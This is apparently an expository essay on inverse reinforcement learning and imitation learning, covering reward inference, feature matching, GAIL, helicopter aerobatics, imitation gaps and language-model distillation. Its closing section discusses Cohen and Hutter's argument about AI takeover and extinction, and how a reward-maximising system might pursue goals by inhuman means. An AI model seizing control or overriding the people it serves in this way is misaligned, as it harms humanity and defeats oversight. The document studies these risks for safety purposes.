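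R(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(a|s) / π(a*|s)]

where a* is the action she takes most often in state s. That action is worth 0 and all the others are worth less than 0 (or the same, if there is a tie). The best total anyone can earn from any state is therefore 0, which makes the value Q*(s, a) equal to the immediate reward. Putting these values into the Boltzmann formula returns her policy exactly.

### From the reward to the action

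If the app uses the reward function to choose with the same randomness as the model, it reproduces her policy and sends her past the turning on 95% of wet mornings.

A learner that has fitted the Boltzmann model and then maximises reward takes her most likely action in every state. As long as the environment stays the same, this holds for every reward function that fits, because the model makes one action more likely than another exactly when its value is higher. So Christiano's prediction is correct for this model. The app sends her past the turning on every wet morning, including the 5% when she would have got it right.

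The most-likely-action policy can still be much better than the person. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one she does the right thing 90% of the time. She gets through all ten without a mistake on only 35% of attempts, while the learner always does. The right action only has to be her most common one, so the learner still gets it right if she chooses it 40% of the time and each of three wrong actions 20% of the time. But if she is right 45% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the learner makes that mistake at every step. Cannell thought this policy sounded the same as training a system to reproduce human ability, but it reproduces only a person's regular mistakes, not her random ones.

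The maximum causal entropy model gives a different result when the learner maximises reward. Suppose a man goes into town on 60% of Saturdays and stays at home the other 40%. In town he does one of four things, each equally often, and at home he always reads. A digital assistant has learned his habits and now plans his Saturdays.

With β = 1 and no discounting, a Saturday in town has a total reward of log 0.6 + log 0.25, or −1.90, and one at home has log 0.4 + log 1, or −0.92. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the assistant is comparing 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 with 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The assistant therefore keeps him at home every week, although he usually goes out. The other reward functions that fit his behaviour differ from this one only by terms that work like potential shaping, so they lead to the same choice.

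| Behaviour model | How the learner acts | What the man does on Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy | With the model's randomness | Goes to town on 60%, stays at home on 40% |
| Boltzmann | Maximises reward | Always goes to town |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises reward | Always stays at home |

In the last row, the learner looks for the most likely whole sequence of actions rather than the most likely next action. Each point where he might do any of several things lowers the total, so the learner favours the parts of his life where he is most predictable. With a discount factor below about 0.29, the learner would give the second choice so little weight that it would send him to town.

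This row is a counterexample to the strongest version of Christiano's prediction, that *all* the models lead to the most likely action. Whether the assistant helps the man depends on whether the model is right about him. According to the model, each thing he does in town is worth about 1 less to him than reading at home, and he ends up in town mainly because there are four ways to spend the day there. If that is true, the assistant has corrected his mistake. In the earlier example of the two gates, the same rule finds the commuter's best route, which starts at the front gate, although she usually leaves by the side. But if the man likes town and enjoys variety, the assistant has replaced what he wanted with reading at home.

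### From matching features to matching everything

The learners so far inferred a reward function first and copied as a consequence. The algorithm by Abbeel and Ng aims at a kind of copy from the start. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as which lane a car is in. For each policy π it computes the *feature expectations* μ(π), a list of the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where w is the unknown list of weights. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then for all the weights that Abbeel and Ng allow,

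|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)| ≤ ε

where π_E is the expert's policy. The learner therefore performs almost as well as the expert without knowing the weights. But the inequality works in both directions, so the learner can't do more than ε better than the expert either. Writing on Arbital, Christiano concluded that the method would never outperform the expert and "will reproduce every linearly measurable quirk of the expert's demonstration."

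Abbeel and Ng describe the result differently, as performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. Their algorithm produces a list of policies, and the descriptions differ because there are two ways to use the list. One is to mix the policies at random in proportions that match the expert's features, and Christiano's limit applies to this mixture. The other is for a person to inspect the list and pick a policy. At least one policy on the list is no more than ε worse than the expert and may be much better, but finding it takes human judgement.

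Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that their method copies behaviour whether it is good or bad. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent about 12% of the time in collision and the learned driver about 13%. In the "nice" style, both avoided collisions almost completely and spent about 60% of the time in the right lane. Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection, but they were looking for policies that matched the demonstrations well.

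If a clumsy driver had hit as many cars by accident as the nasty driver hit on purpose, with the same averages for the other features, the algorithm would have received exactly the same information. It would therefore have matched the clumsy driver's collision rate too.

How closely the learner copies the expert depends on how detailed the features are. If the only features are the lanes, the learner can brake and accelerate as it likes. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for each pair of state and action lets it learn completely general rewards. But matching those features means taking every action in every state as often as the expert does, which leaves the learner no freedom to act differently.

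Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a similar result for maximum causal entropy IRL. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where the sum runs over all time steps t. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, since dividing ρ(s, a) by its total over all the actions in state s gives back the policy. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign changed. Their version of IRL looks for the cost function c that maximises

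min over π of [cost of π − H(π)] − cost of the expert

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The first term is the best that any policy can do under c when it also gets credit for being unpredictable. IRL therefore makes the expert look as good as possible compared with the alternatives. A reinforcement learner then looks for the best policy under the resulting costs, with the same credit for unpredictability.

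Ho and Ermon proved that if c can be any function of states and actions, with no penalty on complicated ones, the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Their proof uses the theory of constrained optimisation, but a simpler argument shows the main idea. Suppose the best policy under the current costs takes some action in some state more often than the expert does. Raising the cost of that action slightly then adds more to the first term than to the expert's cost, so the current costs did not maximise the difference between the two. If the policy takes the action less often than the expert, lowering its cost also increases the difference. The search can therefore stop only when the policy takes each action in each state as often as the expert does.

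This result is the most general of the three because it describes a whole procedure, not just one reward function that fits. It covers a learner that chooses its actions with the same randomness as the behaviour model, as in the first row of the Saturday table.

Ho and Ermon concluded from this that a learner that only needs to imitate does not have to recover the cost function first, and they gave an algorithm that learns the policy directly. The algorithm is closely related to *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Ten years later, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes the method as minimising the difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, minus an entropy term.

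*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an Arbital page about training a system to answer questions as a person would, also shows the overlap between imitation and IRL, though it doesn't mention IRL. One of the two approaches it discusses pits an imitator against a distinguisher that tries to tell the imitator's answers from a person's, much as Ho and Ermon's algorithm does. The other scores a system by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Many IRL methods use a very similar standard, choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

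IRL does have an advantage over the simplest form of imitation, which trains a system to predict the expert's action in each state, but the advantage is only that IRL copies better. A system trained to predict actions makes small errors, which lead it into states where it has seen fewer examples and makes larger errors. Ho and Ermon note that IRL avoids this problem because it compares whole sequences of behaviour. This comparison favours returning from an unfamiliar state to where the expert would be.

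### When the copy is exact

These results hold only if the reward function can assign a separate number to each action in each state. Suppose the navigation app's reward function could depend only on minutes and effort, and the rest of her rides showed that she likes short, easy journeys. The function could not then make missing the turning attractive, so the app would have to treat it as a mistake and would tell her to turn.

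Restricting rewards to states doesn't prevent exact copying if the states are detailed enough. If a state includes the demonstrator's last action, the learner can reward that action, which is why Christiano's prediction required a rich set of states. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) deals with learners that observe only states and base their rewards on moves between them. For these learners, IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that makes each move about as often as the demonstrator does. Riding past a turning is a move from one place to another, so such a learner would copy it.

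The learner also needs enough data to overcome any preference for simple rewards. Suppose the app starts with a simple reward function based on minutes and effort, under which she would miss the turning on 12% of wet mornings. A more complicated one adds that she likes to ride past this turning in the rain, and under it she would do so on 99% of wet mornings. If the addition takes 20 bits to write down, a simplicity prior like the one described earlier makes the complicated version about a million times less probable. But if she misses the turning on seven wet mornings in a row, the probability of that under the simple version is only about 1 in 2.8 million, so the complicated version becomes the more probable of the two.

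The change is this fast because the noisy models treat errors as independent. Under these models, a person who does the same thing seven times in a row almost certainly means to do it. More data therefore makes the app more confident that she wants to miss the turning. The complicated reward function also predicts her behaviour better, so testing its predictions would only seem to confirm it.

With less data, the prior and the limits on the reward function have more influence. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, observe that assuming the expert is optimal acts as a prior over policies, which lets IRL generalise to states where the expert hasn't been observed. Abbeel and Ng tested this on 128-by-128 grids, where the reward depended on which of 64 regions the agent was in. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only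 a few demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed. In most squares it had no action to copy, so it followed its estimate of what the expert wanted. Their expert was optimal, though, so the test couldn't show whether the learner would have corrected an expert's mistakes.

Practical methods don't match frequencies exactly. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most combinations of state and action, and Ho and Ermon point out that a learner that matched the frequencies exactly would never try them. They therefore add a penalty on cost functions, which makes the match approximate. They also warn that the learner may fail to imitate the expert if the allowed cost functions are too limited to explain the expert's behaviour. That is a defect for their purpose, but a learner that is supposed to correct people's mistakes must fail to reproduce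 some of their behaviour, and it matters which parts.

### Learners that outperformed their demonstrators

Some learners have done better than the people they watched, and in each case at least one condition for an exact copy did not hold.

In theory, a small change to feature matching lets the learner improve on the expert instead of copying her. Ho and colleagues describe both Abbeel and Ng's method and a later variant by Syed and Schapire as a search for the policy that compares best with the expert under the least favourable cost function. Abbeel and Ng allow every feature to count either for or against the learner, so any difference from the expert's feature averages is a disadvantage under some weights, and the safest policy is to match them. Syed and Schapire treat each feature as a cost whose weight can't be negative. Suppose the features are lateness and effort, and the commuter's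 averages are 3 and 2. A policy that averages 2 and 1 is better than hers whatever the weights, so the learner will prefer it to a copy.

The designer's assumption that nobody wants to be late or to work harder than necessary makes the difference by limiting the possible rewards. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the cyclist's behaviour alone could not justify it. If she cycles partly for the exercise, the learner will spare her effort that she wanted to make.

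The best-known practical case is a model helicopter. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, wanted it to perform aerobatics that only very good pilots can manage, and even their expert pilot's demonstrations were imperfect. They assumed that on each flight the pilot was trying to follow the same ideal path, and that the recorded flight was a copy of that path with random errors, running faster or slower in places. Their algorithm

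1. lines up the flights in time, so that the same part of the manoeuvre is compared across all of them;
2. infers the single path that best explains all the flights and that the helicopter could physically follow;
3. uses the new path to improve the alignment and the estimates of how large the errors are, and repeats.

A separate controller then flies the helicopter along the inferred path. The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had programmed the algorithm to make loops round. The controller also flew the "tic-toc" significantly better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. In this manoeuvre, the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing down, like an upside-down pendulum. The team had repeatedly failed to write out a path for it by hand, but the inferred path worked on the first flight.

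Coates and colleagues infer a path rather than a reward function, so their method is closely related to IRL but isn't an example of it. One source of the improvement is that the same path has to explain every flight, so it can't reproduce the wobbles of each one. If five flights each miss the ideal position by an independent error of about a metre, their average misses by about 45 centimetres. A policy that always takes the most likely action would also leave out such random errors, so this part of the result is consistent with Christiano's prediction.

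But averaging would not remove an error that the pilot made on every flight. Coates and colleagues dealt with some of these errors separately. They knew that pilots tend to drift away from their starting position during a manoeuvre, so they added a slowly changing drift to the model of each flight. They also gave the algorithm the kind of advice a novice pilot would get, for example that a good flip stays in one place. The designers thus supplied an account of how the pilot falls short, which the standard noisy models lack.

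In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) describe two further human contributions. They usually collected about ten demonstrations and used only the five or so that were reasonably good, and they chose by hand the reward function that kept the helicopter close to the inferred path. They also extended the method so that the helicopter could perform "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre, from demonstrations of flips alone. That is clearly more than copying, but everyone involved already agreed on what good flying was.

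Reddy and colleagues' assistant for Lunar Lander also did better than unassisted players, because it had learned about their false beliefs from tasks with known rewards, so it could treat their systematic errors as errors.

Another way to separate what people do from what they want is to have someone rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues did this in 2019, and their learner outperformed the demonstrations it had learned from. A common way to use a ranking is to apply the Boltzmann formula to a person's judgement instead of her actions. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two recordings, the probability that she ranks A above B is

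exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose a courier makes the same delivery three times, in 50, 40 and 30 minutes, and ranks the faster runs higher. If each extra minute lowers her reward by 0.1, the formula gives a 73% probability that she ranks the 30-minute run above the 40-minute one. A learner that finds this reward function and then maximises it will look for a 20-minute route, though she has never made the delivery that fast.

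With a ranking, the learner no longer has to assume that her poor runs and good runs are equally sincere attempts to show what she wants. If she made the same needless detour on all three runs out of habit, a rich reward function fitted to her actions would count it as something she likes. A ranking gives no evidence for or against it, because the detour appears in both runs of any comparison and cancels out.

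Because of the same cancellation, the learner must rely on its prior for anything that all the recordings share. Rankings can also mislead the learner about things that vary together. If the courier jumped more red lights on her faster runs, the ranking supports jumping red lights as much as it supports speed, and a learner that tries to improve on her best run may jump more of them than she ever did.

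## What happens when the learner cannot do what the person did?

The results about exact copying assume that the learner can do everything the demonstrator does. But a robot arm may be slower than a hand, and a program may not see what the person sees. The learner then has to choose the closest behaviour it can manage. Which behaviour is closest depends on how we measure it, and several of the usual measures favour behaviour that nobody wants.

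### The block tower

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. On 95% of trials she builds the tower in about 3 seconds. On the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to build the tower, but it can reproduce her collapses almost exactly.

She would presumably like the robot to build the tower slowly. But Christiano observes that under many natural definitions of the best copy, the robot should fail every time. To check this, let h(x) be the probability that the person's trial ends in outcome x, and r(x) the probability that the robot's does. Her probabilities are 0.95 for a fast tower, 0.05 for a collapse and 0 for a slow tower. Four common ways of comparing the two are:

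- The *chance of a match* is the probability that one trial by each ends the same way, Σ r(x) h(x).
- The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the robot from the human, KL(robot‖human), is Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/h(x)).
- The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both with their average, m = (r + h)/2. It is ½ KL(r‖m) + ½ KL(h‖m).
- The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences, ½ Σ |r(x) − h(x)|.

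A better copy has a higher chance of a match and lower values of the other three.

| What the robot does | Chance of a match | KL(robot‖human) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.593 | 0.95 |
| Fails on 5% of trials, builds slowly on 95% | 0.25% | infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 |
| Always builds slowly | 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 1 |

A collapse is the only outcome that both the robot and the person ever produce, so the robot matches her most often by always failing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for that policy is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If the robot ever builds a slow tower, the formula divides by her zero probability of building one, and the divergence becomes infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite, but it falls steadily as the robot fails more often.

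Total variation is the exception, because it gives the first two rows the same score. Any robot that fails on at least 5% of trials gets 0.95. In either case, an observer who saw a single trial and knew both sets of probabilities could tell with 97.5% accuracy whether the person or the robot had performed it. Christiano writes that always failing also makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person. That is true if the observer states a probability and we score its logarithm, which leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If we only count correct guesses, the useless robot is no harder to tell apart from the person than the useful one.

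Reversing the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't help. Training a system to give high probability to what a person did amounts to minimising the reversed divergence, KL(human‖robot). This is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never builds a fast tower. If it did build one by luck on some small, fixed fraction of trials, it could lower the divergence only by making collapses more likely, so it would again fail as often as possible.

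The problem also arises when the robot fails unintentionally. In another version of the example, Christiano's robot copies the person's quick movements but lacks her skill, so the tower falls every time. Stacking slowly would have worked, but she never demonstrated it.

By these measures, a slow tower is no closer to a fast tower than a collapse is. Matching averages of features, as Abbeel and Ng's method does, is less strict. If the only feature is whether the tower stands, a robot that builds slowly on 95% of trials matches her perfectly. Suppose we add the time taken as a second feature, and a collapse takes 2 seconds. The best match then depends on the unit of time the designer chooses. With seconds, the robot whose averages are closest to hers builds the tower on only 13% of trials, because each slow tower moves its average time so far from hers. With minutes, it builds the tower on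 94%.

The blocks are a toy example, and a designer would notice a robot that kept dropping them. Christiano has said he was mainly concerned about a more ambitious plan, in which a system learns to imitate a person who already has AI assistants. Each new system would then help produce the behaviour that the next one imitates. However capable the systems were, repeating this process would eventually produce a team of a person and AI assistants that the next system could not match.

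### Inferring a reward doesn't automatically help

A robot that knew why the person was stacking blocks could pursue the same aim at its own pace. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that aim, but with simple models of human behaviour it still leads the robot to attempt exact imitation.

Suppose the robot has watched the person in 1,000 trials, which produced 949 fast towers, 50 collapses and one slow tower. It assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and treats the three outcomes as options she chose between. In this model, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. The robot therefore infers that a collapse is worth ln(949/50) = 2.9 less to her than a fast tower, and that a slow tower is worth ln(50/1) = 3.9 less than a collapse. It can't build a fast tower, so it picks the option it ranks second and knocks the tower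 down.

The value of β affects the size of the gap but not its direction. The maximum causal entropy model gives the same result, since she makes only one choice per trial. Throwing away the fast towers, on the grounds that the robot can't use them, makes no difference either, because the odds between two options in these models don't depend on what else was available.

Limiting the reward function to a few features, which would have corrected the missed turning, doesn't help here. Suppose the reward is a for a standing tower minus b for each second, and collapses again take 2 seconds. The record then fits exactly with a = 3.9 and b = 0.98. The robot infers that she is extremely impatient, since a slow tower takes 8 seconds longer than a collapse, and those seconds reduce the reward by 7.8, twice what a standing tower adds. The robot therefore still knocks the tower down, even though both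 features are sensible.

The mistake is to treat collapses as choices. Suppose the robot instead assumes that she chooses between trying to build fast and building slowly, and that about 5% of her fast attempts go wrong. She then chose to build fast 999 times and slowly once, so a fast attempt is worth ln 999 = 6.9 more to her than a slow tower. That is one equation with two unknowns:

(0.95a − 2.95b) − (a − 10b) = 6.9

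(The 2.95 is the average length of a fast attempt in seconds.) It holds if a tower is worth 5 and the penalty per second is about 1.02, which makes a slow tower 3.1 worse than a collapse. It holds equally well if a tower is worth 20 and the penalty is about 1.12, which makes a slow tower 11 better than a collapse. The robot can no longer tell from the trials which of its two options is better, so it has to rely on its prior. A prior under which people who stack blocks usually care a good deal about the tower would lead it to build slowly.

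### Good demonstrators leave out what a weaker learner needs

A more skilful demonstrator would make this problem worse. Christiano points out that if the person built a perfect tower quickly on every trial, her behaviour would give no evidence about trade-offs between imperfections. The robot couldn't infer how much quality to give up for speed, or whether she would prefer a tall tower or a stable one if it couldn't build one that was both.

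Skalse and colleagues found that an optimal demonstrator reveals little about the rewards away from her best route. This is a problem only for a learner that can't follow that route, because it needs to know those other rewards to choose a different one.

Christiano gives another example, a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The learner trains against a second system that tries to distinguish the learner's games from the human's, and this system may learn that any player who collects a star is the human. The learner then pursues stars it can't collect and may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

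Christiano presents this as a way Abbeel and Ng's scheme can fail, but whether it fails depends on whether the designer uses the policy or the reward function it produces. Suppose the only features are points and stars, and the learner can match the human's points but can't get any stars. The policy whose average features are closest to the human's still scores as many points as the human. However, the reward function that best separates the human from the learner puts all its weight on stars, so a learner that maximises it has no reason to score points. In this case, copying the human as closely as possible is safer than maximising the inferred reward.

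### What could the demonstrator have done?

The calculations for the tower also assumed that she could have built slowly and decided not to. But she may never have thought of building slowly, or she may have had only 5 seconds on a timer. In either case, the learner could infer nothing about her patience from the fact that she didn't build slowly.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A cheaper bag with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both bags concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

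Freedman and colleagues compared the options a person really has with the options the learner assumes she has. If she does something the learner thought impossible, its assumption is obviously wrong, and they suggest that the learner should fall back on some safe behaviour. They therefore studied cases where her choice was among both the real and the assumed options. A simulated person chose the best route available to her across a grid with patches of lava. The learner inferred her reward with the Boltzmann model and then planned its own route. The researchers measured how much worse this route was than the one the learner would have planned if it had known her real options.

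| Could the person take the best route on either list? | The learner's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The first two losses cancel exactly. If the best route is on both lists, she takes it whichever list is really hers, so swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero whenever she would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped.

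The last row is much worse because her choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one case, she had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner thought she could have taken any of several shorter routes with less lava, and inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. Such cases were uncommon. The median loss was 0 in every row, and the 2.06 comes largely from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

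Most of the lists were random, but one test used a more realistic mistake. The person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, as people tend to. One route avoided the lava entirely but never reached that square, and the learner assumed she had considered and rejected it. Because of this one extra option, the learner badly misjudged her rewards and had a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of listing too many options. That is reasonable advice for their experiments, where the robot could move freely around the grid, but it may be worse advice for a robot that is less able than the person. Adding slow stacking to the block-stacker's list still lets the robot see that she likes fast towers best, but it makes her look impatient, and the robot needs to know how patient she is. Adding the option of knocking the tower down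 on purpose would help. If the robot also knows that slips explain all the collapses, it can tell that she never chose to knock the tower down but did once choose to build slowly. That one slow tower is weak evidence in favour of building.

### Learners that know less than their teachers

Christiano considers a milder form of the problem, in which the person has information that the machine lacks. He thinks the machine can handle this by predicting what she would do given its own sensor readings. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows that this information gap can be a serious problem.

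Suppose a corridor has a goal at one end, ten steps from the middle, where the learner starts. The teacher knows which end it is and walks straight there. The learner sees only one step ahead. As far as the learner can tell, the teacher is equally likely to go left or right, so its most accurate prediction is 50% for each. If the learner chooses each step with those probabilities, it wanders at random until it can see an end, which takes 81 steps on average. It then needs another 10 on average, since the goal may be at the other end. A sensible learner would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn round if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher never searches like this because it already knows where the goal is.

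Weihs and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If o is what the learner sees, the best imitation policy is

π(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | the learner sees o]

A learner that imitates the teacher ends up with the average of the teacher's policies over all the situations that look the same to the learner. The difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's is called the *imitation gap*.

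In one of their tests, the learner faces several doors. The first opens with a fixed code and is worth 1. One of the others is worth 2 and the rest are worth −2, and which door is worth 2 changes every time. The teacher knows which one it is and always opens it, but the learner doesn't know. A learner that copies the teacher therefore opens one of the doors without a code at random, so with four doors it would average −0.67. It could earn 1 by learning the code, but the teacher never uses that door. In the experiment, pure imitation scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0.

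Weihs and colleagues then tried a method that imitates the teacher only where the learner can predict the teacher's action well, and learns from rewards everywhere else. It scored 1, the best possible without knowing which door was good. But the method needs the true reward, which a system that relies on inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have.

They designed some of these tasks to expose the gap, so it's useful to look at the others. When the learner had to find an object in a simulated home, imitation succeeded 13.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning alone. In a task with lava to cross, imitation scored 0.88 out of 1, while reinforcement learning scored 0. When the learner had to search a grid for a goal, imitation was nearly optimal if teacher and learner could see equally far. Imitation did much worse if the teacher could see even slightly farther, although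 the largest differences in view weren't always the most harmful. So an imperfect copy is often much better than nothing, and how good it is depends on what the teacher knew.

### Language models that learn from stronger ones

More recent evidence about learners that can't match their teachers comes from *distillation*, the common practice of training a small language model on a larger one's written solutions.

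Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions, full of checking and reconsidering, with short ones, and solutions from a large teacher with those from a small one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for students from one family of models, Qwen2.5. The two teachers in the last columns have 72 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

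| Student's parameters (billions) | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger students did better with long ones. The same was true in a second family of models. The result for teachers is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because only three of the five smallest students did better with the small teacher. Li and colleagues found that mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites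 later work in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a little long material.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated part of this experiment and compared the results with the students' scores before distillation, which Li and colleagues had left out. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. They then tested 15 reasoning tasks on which students were far behind their teachers and had more to gain. Distillation usually helped on these, and students of a much stronger teacher generally did as well as students of a weaker one, or better. Much of this advantage came from the stronger teacher solving more problems and so supplying more correct examples.

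These results count against any general rule that weak students need weak teachers. But the first result also supports Christiano's concern, since a student that had ignored its teacher would often have scored higher. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave open whether an impossible target caused the lower scores. They mention that the students may have forgotten earlier training, or that the teacher's solutions may have been worse than the material the students first learned from.

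Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, ran a cleaner test, in which teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher was given a correct solution before writing its own. Training the student on 800 of the teacher's correct solutions lowered its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they trained it instead on 800 correct solutions written without help, it scored 51.0%.

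The teacher that could see the solution wrote about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the unaided model wrote about 12,000, and the teacher rarely used words such as "wait" or "maybe". Kim and colleagues conclude that the student learned to sound confident without the information that justified the confidence. It lost the habit of doubting its own work, much as the learner in the corridor never learned to look for the goal. They also report that the same kind of training helps in chemistry, and attribute the harm to varied or unfamiliar problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, also attributes the harm to the kind of hidden information the teacher has, not to self-distillation itself.

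*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that a student trained to match a teacher with hidden information can at best learn the average of what the teacher would write across the possibilities for that information. This is the same result that Weihs and colleagues found, but the paper also gives the size of the remaining error, which equals the amount of information the teacher's next word carries about the hidden solution.

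They measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off the student's attempts partway and having the teacher and the student each finish them. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the right answer on 77% of the attempts that had originally failed, and the student on 37%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the teacher reached it 99% of the time and the student 95%. Training on the teacher's predictions still improved the student by about 3 points, so a target that a learner can't reach isn't always harmful. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 0.14 points. When they trained only on attempts where the student had reached the right answer, all three sizes of model gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points.

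These experiments support the general claim that a learner may perform worse by copying as closely as it can than by other means. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) makes the related claim that a student of limited capacity can become more like its teacher without becoming better at the task. There is little evidence for the more specific claim that a weak imitator will reproduce its teacher's failures. Li, Kajitsuka and Kim removed the teachers' wrong answers before training, so the students had no failures to copy. They could do this because answers to mathematics problems can be checked. There is no such check for what a person values, and in the block tower example, removing the collapses from the record would require already knowing that she didn't want them.

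### The safety case for copying

Some researchers want a faithful copy, although it has seemed a disappointing outcome so far. Christiano himself gives the main reason. A system that predicts what its user would do and then does it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, develop this into an argument about human extinction:

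1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did would then accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The rest of their paper answers six arguments that such a system might still be dangerous. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Describing a goal and its optimal pursuit is often simpler than describing how a human would pursue it, so an imitator might explain some human actions as optimal and then pursue the same goal by inhuman means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely distinguish human plans from optimal ones, because even the most thorough human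 effort looks nothing like seizing control of everything to make sure of success.

Their reply is persuasive for a system that only predicts. It does not cover a system that infers a reward function and then maximises it, because that system does by design what Krueger feared an imitator would do by accident. Cohen and Hutter agree that the two kinds of system differ greatly, and they regard agents that plan over the long term to maximise a reward as the real danger.

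Christiano objects to the fourth step. He expects most realistic systems to be unable to mimic human performance exactly in any rich domain, even if they are better than humans at many other things. An inexact imitator's behavior depends on how it approximates a target it can't reach, so the user no longer has the guarantee. He argues that she wouldn't want it anyway, because the robot should build a slow tower, which she never does.

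How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how closeness is measured. Under KL(robot‖human), the penalty for anything the person would never do is infinite, so a robot with any alternative avoids it. The block-stacker that always fails keeps the guarantee in a sense, because she might have caused each collapse herself, but its stacks collapse 20 times as often as hers. If the only human behavior a robot could copy were something the person does once in a million trials, the robot would do it every time, at a divergence of only 13.8 nats.

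The other measures offer less protection. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693, and total variation can't exceed 1. A robot that always builds slowly already reaches both limits, so one that always set fire to the table would score the same. Training on either measure therefore penalizes all outcomes that the person never produces equally.

So Cohen and Hutter's conclusion can hold even when imitation is imperfect, provided that the system uses the right measure and knows what a person would never do, which in practice it has to learn from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a common safeguard in which a system pursues a reward but is penalized for departing from a learned imitation of a trusted person. The imitation gives some probability to any action unless it has learned that the person would avoid it. The penalty therefore enforces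 the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", which allows many actions in situations that the examples didn't cover.

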